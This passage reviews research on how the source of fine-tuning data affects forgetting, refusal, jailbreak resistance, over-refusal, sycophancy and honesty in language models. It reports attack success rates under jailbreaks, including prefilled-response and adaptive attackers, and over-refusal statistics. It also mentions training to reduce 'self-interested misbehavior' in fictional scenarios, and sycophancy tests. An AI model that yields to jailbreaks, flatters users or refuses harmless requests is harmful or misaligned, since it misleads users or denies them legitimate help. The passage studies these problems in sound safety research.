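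The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the nearest perfect policy is the starting model restricted to its correct answers. Its divergence here is 0.22, compared with 1.61 for a policy that always answers "2". Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient methods converge to the nearest perfect policy under certain conditions. One is that the possible policies form a convex set, which isn't generally true of neural networks. The theorem also uses KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting. This may matter little, because the theorem's direction explained 93% of the variation in the digit task.

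SFT on fixed data can cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues found this when they trained the digit network on labels calculated to keep it as close as possible to its starting point. SFT on data from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. In this account, forgetting depends on how far the data move the model from its starting point, and labels from humans or other models can move it a long way without improving accuracy.

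The same paper has the most direct link to preference training. On the chemistry task, it tested SimPO, a method similar to DPO but without a reference model, using correct answers from the SFT data and wrong answers from an external model. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. An on-policy method trained only on correct answers caused about as little as GRPO, so training against wrong answers doesn't explain why GRPO caused less forgetting than SFT. DPO's reference model might have reduced the forgetting, but the experiment didn't test this.

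### A model's own answers can also go stale

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar gap with larger models. For SFT they used correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points, where a negative drop means a small improvement:

| Training task | SFT gain | SFT drop on other tasks | GRPO gain | GRPO drop on other tasks |
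|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases, so the penalty wasn't the main source of protection.

The same paper also tested SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama, this reduced the drop from 26.2 to 6.9 points when the task was following instructions, but made it slightly larger for the other two tasks (34.6 against 28.9 points for general knowledge). When the model instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass over the data, it forgot little or nothing. This resembles the earlier finding that online DPO works well when the sampling model is slightly out of date.

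The KL explanation does not easily account for this result. A model's own correct answers are samples from the nearest policy that always answers correctly, so training on them should barely move the model. Yet this training moved the small Llama much further than GRPO did, with a KL divergence of 52 against 2.6 on the instruction task. Perhaps SFT fits the particular answers in the dataset too closely instead of learning the distribution they came from. KL divergence also predicted forgetting less well here. Its correlation with the drop was 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. Staying close to the starting model seems to help, but Chen and colleagues give good reason to doubt that distance alone determines what a model forgets.

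### An unfamiliar way of reasoning

Experiments from May 2026 found damage to abilities unrelated to the training data. The researchers trained models on other models' answers to ordinary chat prompts, then tested them on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Scores for general knowledge and instruction following mostly held up. Mathematics scores fell sharply for some combinations of models, especially on problems that need long reasoning, and removing the few mathematics questions from the training data didn't help.

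Qwen models also lost ability after training on text from stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so imitating weaker teachers doesn't fully explain the damage. The researchers think the loss probably occurs because a model learns to reason in a style it has never practised. For example, Qwen models normally set out their mathematics with headings and typeset formulas, but they stopped doing so after training on answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Starting a response with some of the original model's words improved the rest of it.

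A small amount of training on chat answers that the model had written before the damage usually restored most of its mathematical performance. This is the strongest evidence that the ability had largely survived, because those answers didn't teach the tested mathematics. In another test, the researchers mixed other models' answers with the model's own and marked each kind with a different label in the prompt. Mathematical performance then fell only when the prompt had the label for the other models' answers.

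### Mixing in the model's own outputs

A developer would rather prevent the damage than repair it. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tried this with Qwen3-32B. They trained it on 9,963 responses in which Claude Opus applied a philosophy of impermanence, with the aim of making self-interested misbehavior rarer. To this they added 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to unrelated, generic prompts, about 23% of the mixture. The table shows accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the average rate of misbehavior in two kinds of fictional scenario:

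| Training data | GPQA | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's responses | 48% | 2–3% |
| Qwen's own responses applying the philosophy | 61% | 12% |
| Claude's responses mixed with Qwen's generic answers | 69% | 4% |
| Claude's responses, then Qwen's generic answers | 71% | 41% |

Mixing in Qwen's answers from the start kept almost all of the ability and most of the new behavior. Adding them afterwards restored the ability but undid the new behavior. The second result comes from a separate run, so the exact size of the contrast is uncertain.

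GPQA accuracy was 72% when Qwen answered the generic prompts but only 39% when Claude Sonnet answered the same prompts, so extra generic data was not enough by itself. This was a single run, but it supports the view that the replayed text has to suit the model being trained.

The text doesn't have to come from that exact model. In tests on the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, de la Fuente and Conmy had different models rewrite the same training responses. Rewrites by a larger Qwen model preserved GPQA accuracy about as well as the student's own rewrites, while those by GPT-4.1 and Sonnet lowered it. The damage was greater when the student assigned the text a lower probability. The May experiments showed only a weak relationship between probability and damage, and training on lists of random-looking numbers did little harm in those experiments, even though the lists were hard to predict. Improbable text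 may do the most damage when it also changes how a model reasons.

Protection again involved a tradeoff, because the student's own rewrites taught the intended behavior less strongly than GPT-4.1's. The comparison also relied mainly on GPQA, and a general knowledge test showed no clear difference between the sources.

Ignoring some of the other model's tokens can also reduce the damage. In the Claude experiment, ignoring the 5% of tokens to which Qwen assigned the lowest probability raised GPQA accuracy from 48% to 63%. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly reduced the loss of general ability by ignoring tokens where the model confidently predicted something else. Both results suggest that a small share of the text causes much of the damage.

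### Smaller training steps

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, argue that many reports of forgetting come from setting the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, too high. They trained several models on medical calculations and on classifying online shopping products. At a rate of $10^{-6}$, the models usually learned the new task about as well as at rates 5 to 20 times higher, and lost much less of their other abilities.

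*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a clear example. Its models trained on mathematics, and the table shows their scores on two competition exams and on IFEval:

| SFT learning rate | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3% | 8.8% | 73.9% |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 22.1% | 23.0% | 54.4% |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 21.3% | 22.5% | 68.9% |

The lower rate gave up less than one point in mathematics and avoided about three quarters of the loss in instruction following.

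Lin and colleagues also derive a bound. For a fixed improvement $\Delta$ on the new task, the loss on text that the model already predicts well is at most

$$k_1\Delta+k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of each step in the model's probabilities, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term, so even this argument doesn't promise that the loss will vanish. Both constants grow with the size of the updates on tokens that the model finds improbable. Such tokens usually reflect missing knowledge or a mismatch in style, which connects the learning rate to the question of who wrote the data. A model far from the data's style needs smaller steps to get the same guarantee.

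The newest version of this reply, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, November 2026), directly challenges the case for on-policy training. It repeated experiments from both research groups that had blamed off-policy data. On a tool-use task, lowering the learning rate and batch size reduced Qwen2.5-7B's gain in new skill by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points of older ability. In the worst case from Chen and colleagues, where Llama learned general knowledge, better settings let SFT match GRPO's gain with almost no forgetting. Chen's group had also tried a lower learning rate, but only on the model's own answers, and it fell short on the new task.

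Joshi and colleagues also compared SFT with self-distillation, an on-policy method in which the model writes its own answer and learns from the probabilities given by a copy that can see the example answer. With well-chosen settings, SFT was competitive on chemistry and tool use, but it was clearly worse on legal questions. With losses elsewhere limited to 3 points, SFT gained 7.3 points and self-distillation gained 18.5. Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. On-policy training therefore offers some protection, but off-policy SFT doesn't have to cause severe forgetting.

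A lower learning rate isn't always safer. When *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base for one pass over reasoning data, its IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ and to 40.5% at $10^{-5}$. The paper finds that performance outside the training domain can fall early in training and recover later, so a slow run may stop at the low point. Even the lower rate was ten times the rate Lin and colleagues recommend, and the model was a base model without instruction training. Still, a developer can't rely on a rule to choose a learning rate without testing the trained model.

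None of these papers establishes how much forgetting ordinary DPO causes, and Joshi and colleagues list preference optimization among the open questions. But their results suggest caution about comparisons that train SFT and DPO at very different learning rates, such as the earlier one on EuroLLM.

### Are the abilities erased or only masked?

Most of the evidence favors masking over erasure. Training on about 3,000 answers to generic prompts brought Qwen's GPQA score back to its starting level, though those answers can't have taught it difficult science. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the drop came from tests in which the model has to write a solution or response, while scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense stayed fairly stable. The most extreme loss also looks like masking. After Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic puzzles with SFT, its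 win rate in general chat fell from 41.6% to zero. The model had probably begun to treat every prompt as a puzzle, since two passes over the puzzles are unlikely to have erased everything it had learned about conversation.

Masking can involve lower accuracy as well as missing or badly formatted answers. After one training run on Claude's responses, de la Fuente and Conmy could find a final answer in only about 71% of Qwen's GPQA attempts, down from 98% before training. Longer time limits didn't help, and Qwen was also less accurate on the questions it did finish. This doesn't prove that Qwen had lost the underlying ability, because they measured its performance before any recovery training.

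Training on another model's text may still erase some abilities. In the May experiments, giving a damaged model up to 64 attempts narrowed its gap with the original model but did not close it, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama recovered only partly after training that changed all its weights. Researchers have tested recovery mainly on mathematics and science, where a loss is easy to notice.

Pretraining therefore gives some protection, though much less than immunity, because much of what it taught can survive later training that makes it hard to use. Users still have a degraded model until a developer notices that an ability is masked and restores it. The repair can also remove what the later training was meant to teach, as it did when Qwen's misbehavior returned to 41%.

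## Refusal and resistance to jailbreaks

A model can keep its scores in mathematics and general knowledge and still become much easier to misuse. Researchers measure this with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. Some tests use plain requests, and others use jailbreaks, which disguise a request or manipulate the conversation to get an answer the model would normally refuse to give. Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, so researchers measure the share it refuses, called over-refusal.

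### Similar benchmark scores, very different attack rates

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared seven ways of building preference pairs for safety training. They used six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and first fine-tuned each one on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. Each model then made three passes of DPO over pairs built from the same 10,000 prompts. The table shows attack success rates for three of the models and the average for all six:

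| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen, from the dataset | Model's own | 64% | 56% | 68% | 57% |
| A larger open model's | Model's own | 50% | 62% | 68% | 55% |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 56% | 52% | 66% | 54% |
| Best from the six models | Worst from the six models | 26% | 17% | 40% | 28% |
| Dataset's pair, labeled by people | Dataset's pair, labeled by people | 27% | 25% | 41% | 26% |
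| Best from eleven models | Worst from eleven models | 30% | 5% | 39% | 22% |
| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 16% | 3% | 29% | 14% |

A reward model picked the best and worst responses mentioned in the table. Every model had its lowest attack rate when trained on its own pairs. Wang and colleagues warn especially against pairing a stronger model's response with the model's own, but human-chosen responses did just as badly when used in place of the stronger model's. A second set of 10,000 prompts, from Anthropic's harmlessness data, gave similar results.

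When the same recipes used UltraFeedback prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's average over five general benchmarks stayed between 0.56 and 0.58. Some individual scores changed more. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when GPT-4o's responses were paired against its own than with the original pairs (0.37 versus 0.47), but higher on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (0.50 versus 0.39). These scores come from separate training runs, so they don't show that the models with high attack rates had kept their general abilities.

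The safety test used only 100 requests. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. With so few requests, a measured attack success rate of 30% is uncertain by about 9 percentage points in either direction. Many of the smaller differences in the table could therefore be noise, but the gap between the first three rows and the rest is too large and consistent to be noise. The requests were also plain, so the test measures refusal more than resistance to jailbreaks. The results leave out the models' attack success rates before DPO, so we can't tell whether the worst pairs made the models less safe or merely failed to make them safer.

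A cruder measure, which counts an attack as successful whenever the response lacks a standard refusal phrase, gives a different ranking. By this measure, training on the pairs from eleven models worked best or tied for best on every model. After training on its own pairs, Mistral-7B-v0.3 left out such phrases for 68% of requests, although GPT-4o gave only 3% of Mistral's responses the top rating for harm. Training a model on its own responses may therefore make it less harmful without teaching it the usual wording of a refusal.

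### How a model can learn style instead of safety

Wang and colleagues attribute the first three recipes' failure to how easy the paired responses are to tell apart. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred responses and the model wrote the dispreferred ones, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. A simple linear classifier could also separate the two almost perfectly. The model could therefore minimize the loss by favoring GPT-4o's style, without learning anything about harm.

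The DPO loss allows this because the strength of each pair's push on the model is proportional to

$$\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_l)-s_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$$

which starts at 0.5. Once a difference in style has opened a gap of 5 between the two implicit rewards, the factor is about 0.007 and the push is 75 times weaker. The pair then has almost nothing left to teach, even if the model still answers harmful requests.

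However, nobody has identified the stylistic cue. Wang and colleagues tested three candidates on pairs of human-chosen and self-written responses, which had given an attack rate of 51%. The rate was 49% when they equalized the average lengths, 53% when they kept only pairs that were equally relevant to the prompt, and 60% when they removed leftover formatting marks. Style is still a plausible explanation, but these obvious features don't account for the result.

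The labels may have mattered as much as the style. The three worst recipes labeled each response only by who wrote it, without comparing the two texts. If GPT-4o and the model both refused, the model could learn from the pair only to prefer GPT-4o's wording. In the other four recipes, people or a reward model had judged the responses. Wang and colleagues also describe a version in which a reward model chose between the stronger model's responses and the model's own. Safety results for that version would have separated the effect of mixed authors from the effect of unjudged labels, but their full table of safety results omits it.

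The remaining rows suggest that text from other sources isn't the main problem. The dataset's human-labeled pairs, none of which the model in training wrote, gave less than half the attack rate of the first three recipes. The pool of responses from eleven models, including GPT-4o, did slightly better still. The fairest test of authorship compares this pool with the model's own responses, since a reward model chose the pairs in both cases. Training on its own responses gave each of the six models a lower attack rate, by an average of 8 points. That advantage is much smaller than the 32 to 35 points between the pool and the worst recipes.

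### When pairs are too similar

The two responses in a pair can also be too hard to tell apart. Across all the models and recipes, Wang and colleagues found the lowest attack rates when the linear classifier had moderate difficulty separating the responses, and higher rates when it could barely separate them. This fits the experiment by Razin and colleagues in which training on pairs of near-identical refusals made models refuse less.

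Both dangers arise because the label mostly concerns something other than harm. It rewards word choice when the responses are too similar and an author's style when they are too different. A more useful pair would contain two responses in the same style, only one of them harmful.

A model can write its own pairs of safe and harmful responses as long as it still gives some harmful answers. This probably explains why self-written pairs worked for Wang and colleagues but failed for Razin and colleagues, whose models already refused most requests before training. The explanation is untested because Wang and colleagues don't report how many of their pairs were of this kind.

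Training on existing preference pairs can also make a fairly safe model less safe. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) ran DPO on four instruction-tuned models using SafeRLHF, a public dataset whose responses come from Alpaca models. Half of the preferences concerned helpfulness and half safety. The average attack success rate across seven tests rose from 3.8% to 15.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 4.6% to 8.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It fell slightly for the other two models.

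The Alpaca models' responses may have been less safe than what Llama-3 already wrote. But a helpfulness label can also mark the fuller of two harmful answers as better, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the responses. BFPO, another method trained on the same dataset, is designed to balance helpfulness and safety. It lowered Llama-3's attack rate to 2.5%, below the 3.5% that Li and colleagues reached with their own on-policy method. Fixed data from other models can therefore improve safety when the training objective handles the labels well.

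### Using the model as its own safety teacher

Several groups in 2026 replaced preference pairs with self-distillation, the on-policy method that Joshi and colleagues compared with SFT. For safety training, the teacher is a frozen copy of the model whose prompt includes an instruction to behave safely, rather than an example answer. The student responds without that instruction.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, call their version OPSA. The safety tax in the title is the reasoning ability that a model loses in safety training. They compared OPSA with two kinds of SFT on five reasoning models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. ThinkSafe trains a model on responses that it wrote earlier, with an instruction to refuse harmful requests. SafeChain uses responses from a 70-billion-parameter model. These are the averages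 over the five models:

| Training | Harmful responses | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3 |
| SafeChain (another model's text) | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe (own text, fixed) | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8 |
| OPSA (own text, fresh) | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9 |

ThinkSafe and OPSA used prompts from the same source and the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes, and both updated all of the model's weights. ThinkSafe reduced reasoning ability by 3.5 points, so training on text the model wrote itself did not protect it. OPSA reduced reasoning ability by only 0.4 points on average, although the smallest model lost 3.7. OPSA also increased over-refusal in one case, with Qwen3-1.7B refusing 11.9% of harmless requests, compared with 4.6% after ThinkSafe.

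Besides sampling fresh responses, OPSA trained on the teacher's full set of probabilities at each token, while ThinkSafe imitated one stored response. Fu and colleagues also chose the instruction for OPSA's teacher from 30 candidates, picking the one that most often turned an unsafe response into a safe one. In a separate test, they trained three models with instructions that succeeded on 9% to 78% of requests, and the more successful instructions always produced safer students.

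Training a model on its own samples does not protect it when the correction is wrong. Li and colleagues limited their distillation to 50 refusal-related tokens, which they identified from a teacher's refusals. When they instead identified the tokens from Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses before distillation, the list was mostly paragraph breaks. Training on those tokens raised the attack rate on one benchmark from 1% to 75%.

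Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in reasoning performance to where in the response the corrections occur. On harmful requests, the teacher and the untrained model disagreed mainly within the first ten tokens, where a model commits to answering or refusing. SFT gives every token equal weight, so in a 500-token response those ten tokens supply only 2% of the terms in the loss. Distillation changes little where the teacher and student already agree.

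The jailbreak results partly support this account. OPSA helped most against attacks that supply the opening words of the model's response, none of which succeeded on Qwen3-1.7B or Qwen3-8B. It was less reliable against an attacker that revises its prompts after seeing the model's replies, and did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models. After OPSA, only 0.7% of attempts with a collection of human-written jailbreaks succeeded against Qwen3-8B, but at least one jailbreak worked for 62% of the harmful requests, compared with 91% after ThinkSafe.

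### Giving the same answer to plain and disguised requests

Consistency training uses a different contrast between teacher and student. The teacher sees a plain request and the student sees the same request in disguise, so that the student learns to respond as if the disguise weren't there. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the student write a response $y$ to the disguised request $\tilde x$. At each token, they measure

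$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid \tilde x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the frozen teacher and $x$ is the plain request. If the student begins to comply, its next words are likely under $\pi_\theta$ and unlikely under $\pi_T$, so $\delta_t$ is large and training makes those words less likely. The baseline was SFT on responses that the same model had written to the plain requests before training. The model is the author in both cases, so the comparison concerns fresh against stored responses.

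Han and colleagues first tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, by adding a user's incorrect suggestion to multiple-choice questions. Across three models, the share of answers that matched the suggestion fell from 15.4% to 11.2% with SFT and to 8.1% with on-policy training. Some of these answers were mistakes the models would have made anyway. The suggestion itself added 6 to 13 percentage points before training, 3 to 7 after SFT and 1 to 4 after on-policy training.

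For jailbreaks, they trained on 100 harmful requests and tested on others, using fixed disguises and an adaptive attacker. The attacker was another language model, trained separately against each defended model and allowed up to 40 attempts per request. The last three columns show accuracy on difficult science questions, mathematics and precise instructions:

| Model | Training | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
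|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 32% | 95% | 41% | 89% | 84% |
| | SFT | 0% | 17% | 39% | 88% | 45% |
| | On-policy | 0% | 0% | 43% | 89% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 38% | 100% | 57% | 81% | 84% |
| | SFT | 4% | 12% | 17% | 57% | 77% |
| | On-policy | 0% | 1% | 38% | 59% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 36% | 94% | 63% | 91% | 74% |
| | SFT | 0% | 0% | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| | On-policy | 1% | 0% | 58% | 88% | 62% |

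(The averages for SFT under adaptive attack in the paper's abstract and main text don't match its full results, which the table uses.)

The two methods perform almost the same against fixed attacks, but on-policy training does clearly better against the adaptive attacker on both Qwen models. After SFT, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, resisted every adaptive attack, but it scored 4% on a four-choice test where guessing would give 25%. It had evidently stopped giving usable answers, which would make it hard to misuse, so attack rates need to be checked against a measure of ability.

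The ability losses after SFT are weak evidence against training on fixed data. In the jailbreak runs, SFT used ten times the learning rate of on-policy training, and the two methods also differed in the number of passes and responses per prompt. In other experiments, lower learning rates prevented much of the forgetting caused by SFT, so a better-tuned baseline might have lost far less. On-policy training also reduced some abilities. Qwen3-8B lost 19 points in science and 22 in mathematics, and Qwen3-4B lost 16 on precise instructions. Han and colleagues did not compare their method with DPO.

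Consistency training works only if the teacher already behaves well on the plain request. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) started with 400 harmful requests and, for each model, kept those that the model refused in plain form but answered in at least one of four disguises. This left 44% for Gemma-3-4B, 34% for Llama-3.1-8B and 16% for Qwen3-4B.

This dependence supports a limited form of version (c) of the immunity claim. A suitable prompt can already bring out good behavior in these models, so training only has to make it more dependable. But pretraining alone doesn't provide that starting point. Li and colleagues note that their method needs a model that can already refuse, as instruction-tuned models can but purely pretrained ones can't. A developer therefore can't count on broad pretraining to protect a behavior that came mostly from later training.

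### Over-refusal and the source of harmless answers

On-policy training also seems to reduce the cost of following a new safety policy, though over-refusal depends on more than who writes the responses. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, started from a written policy and had a strong language model produce harmful requests that would violate it. They compared SFT on safe responses from that stronger model with two on-policy methods. One was self-distillation from a teacher that could read the policy, and the other was GRPO with a reward model that applied the policy. The figures are averages over three models of 3 to 14 billion parameters:

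| Training | Harmful responses | Harmless requests refused | Ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 5.7% | 40.1 |
| SFT on a stronger model's responses | 5.8% | 21.7% | 35.3 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 5.5% | 17.5% | 39.8 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 4.9% | 10.3% | 40.5 |

SFT, GRPO and self-distillation made the models about equally safe. The two on-policy methods, GRPO and self-distillation, preserved general ability, while SFT lost nearly 5 points. But GRPO caused almost as much over-refusal as SFT. Training on a model's own responses may protect its general ability, but whether it keeps answering harmless requests also depends on what the training signal rewards. The comparison held the models and the policy fixed but changed both the loss and who wrote the responses, and self-distillation also used a filtered set of requests.

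López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, came closer to isolating the effect of who wrote the training answers. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. Training on refusals alone made the model refuse far too much, so they added about 5,000 harmless prompts with answers. The answers came from SafeChain in one version and from Qwen itself in the other. The two versions shared 4,953 of these prompts, the refusal data and the training settings.

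After four passes, the version trained with SafeChain's answers refused 15.2% of 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, while the version trained with Qwen's own answers refused 5.2%. With a different set of refusal data, the rates were 25.2% and 4.4%. Changing the random seed moved the rate by up to 8 points in other runs, so the first difference is only slightly larger than the noise, but the second is well above it.

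The loss penalized any change from the original model's next-token probabilities along each answer, rather than training the model to imitate the answer. This helps explain the effect, because the penalty protects behavior on the partial responses Qwen is likely to reach in use when Qwen wrote the answers, but on text Qwen would rarely write when another model wrote them.

The two versions also differed in that a classifier had checked that Qwen's answers weren't refusals, but nobody had checked SafeChain's. This probably wasn't decisive, because in a separate test Qwen's own answers to harmless political prompts reduced over-refusal about as well without the check as with it. López-Ávila and colleagues still caution that they haven't proved which factor was responsible. They also tested only refusals and harmful content, so any loss of ability in mathematics or general knowledge is unknown.

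The lower over-refusal came with a modest increase in unsafe responses on three general safety tests. Including harmless answers in the training data affected this trade-off much more than the source of those answers did. Training one version of the model for twelve passes on refusals alone cut its unsafe response rate from 26.3% to 0.2%, but it then refused 70% of harmless prompts. A version trained with Qwen's own harmless answers refused 3% of harmless prompts but gave unsafe responses 20.6% of the time.

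## Honesty, self-correction and rare misbehaviour

A harmful request is harmful whichever model receives it, so one model's refusal can serve as an example for another. Examples of honesty are harder to reuse, because whether "I don't know" is the right answer depends on what the model being trained has learned. Self-correction has the same difficulty, since a model must correct its own mistakes, and another author's corrections may fix different ones. For rare misbehavior, however, a developer may need examples from elsewhere, because the model's own samples almost never show it.

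### Honesty depends on what the model knows

One question in a public dataset is where Benedict is located, and the correct answer is Hubbard County. If a model learned this fact in pretraining, training on the answer teaches it to use what it learned. If it didn't, training teaches it to name a specific place with no basis. The answer is accurate in both cases, so checking the data for errors doesn't reveal the problem. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) therefore sorts questions by whether the model answered them correctly before training. The trained model should still answer the ones it got right and abstain on the ones it got wrong.

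Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explained how the guessing starts. A model struggles to learn the right answers to questions about unfamiliar subjects, but it can still lower its training loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. Its best blind guess is

$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}}\mathcal L(P,s_i)$$

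where $s_i$ is the training target for question $i$ and $\mathcal L$ is the loss. This guess is the same for every question. In SFT, it is simply the mix of answers that the training data give to unfamiliar questions.

To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The correct letters for familiar questions were spread evenly from A to D, but the targets for unfamiliar questions were always B or C. When tested on new questions, the model favored the correct letter if the question's content was familiar. As the questions became less familiar, its answers approached an even split between B and C.

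They then used trivia questions with written answers. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. When the target for unfamiliar questions was "I don't know", the model abstained more on those questions. But when the same number of "I don't know" targets were assigned to questions in a way that didn't match what the model knew, its abstentions no longer depended on how familiar a question was. Training on another model's honest abstentions would cause the same problem wherever the two models know different things.

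Training on unknown facts can also make a model worse at recalling facts it already knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never produced it in 170 attempts with varied prompts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and the harm appeared mostly after it had learned the unknown facts. After 50 passes over only unknown facts, it correctly answered 55.8% of the test questions that it had originally answered most reliably, compared with 97.5% after the same training on facts that it had sometimes got right.

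Across all their training mixtures, a simple formula predicted test accuracy well:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far. The harm also spread to kinds of question that weren't in the training data, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of answering without knowledge.

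Stopping after 5 to 10 passes or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the damage. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers therefore fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%.

The experiments tested only one model on short factual questions. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that DPO might have a similar effect when its data introduce new facts, but they didn't test it. Ordinary preference training also makes far fewer than 50 passes over its data, which should limit the harm. Still, the experiments show why broad pretraining alone can't rule out the problem. A broader corpus leaves fewer facts unknown, but the developer still has to find out which facts the model lacks.

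### Rewards that follow the model's knowledge

In SFT, the developer must decide in advance which questions the model can't answer. Reinforcement learning can avoid this, because the reward applies to whatever the model currently writes. In a second set of experiments, Kang and colleagues gave the model 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also lost 3 points, guessing could never score lower than abstaining, so the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored zero, answering had a higher expected score only if the chance of being right was above 60%, and the model increasingly abstained.

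*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar reward with GRPO, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same question, which is $(c-w)/G$ if $c$ of $G$ attempts are correct and $w$ are wrong. Abstaining earns 0, so training encourages it exactly when wrong attempts outnumber correct ones. With one correct attempt, four wrong ones and three abstentions, the model learns to abstain more. If it later gets four right and one wrong, the same training discourages abstaining, whereas a fixed preference pair would keep its original label.

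The table shows average results on four question-answering tests for Llama 3.1 8B, without access to documents:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown questions | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| SFT on the model's own reasoning, including abstentions | 31.7% | 56.8% | 11.5% |
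| Online training, only correct answers rewarded | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Online training, abstaining scored as neutral | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

SFT on accurate answers made the model much less honest. SFT on the model's own reasoning also made it slightly less honest, though the same method reduced wrong answers for Qwen2.5-7B. Online training eliminated abstention when the reward treated "I don't know" as a wrong answer. In *KARL* (2026), both SFT and a right-or-wrong reward also eliminated abstention. Fresh samples help with honesty only if the reward treats "I don't know" differently from a wrong answer.

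The fixed "I don't know" labels had another weakness. Wei and colleagues counted a question as unknown only if the model got it wrong in all 256 attempts. A model with a 2% chance of answering correctly will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts, so SFT trains it to answer a question it would normally get wrong. The labels can also go out of date as training changes what the model knows. Wei and colleagues suggest that this is why adding the labels to the three-way reward brought no improvement.

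Training on fixed labels also generalized badly. Wei and colleagues trained models to answer factual questions using documents, then tested them on school mathematics. The model trained with "I don't know" labels abstained on 91.3% of the problems, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. Online training with the three-way reward raised accuracy slightly, to 84.6%.

They also compared DPO with online training, again with access to documents. DPO on a fixed dataset lowered the share of wrong answers only from 54.1% to 51.1%. Collecting new pairs after each round brought it down to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth. With online training, it was 18.8%. The methods used different losses, so fresh samples may not explain the whole difference.

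*Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of authorship, using models that answer questions about images. It compared standard DPO on pairs of the model's own responses with DPO on the same pairs after replacing the preferred responses with the dataset's correct answers. The model's own pairs reduced hallucination considerably more. As in the safety experiments, the model may learn more about style than about accuracy when the two responses in a pair have different authors.

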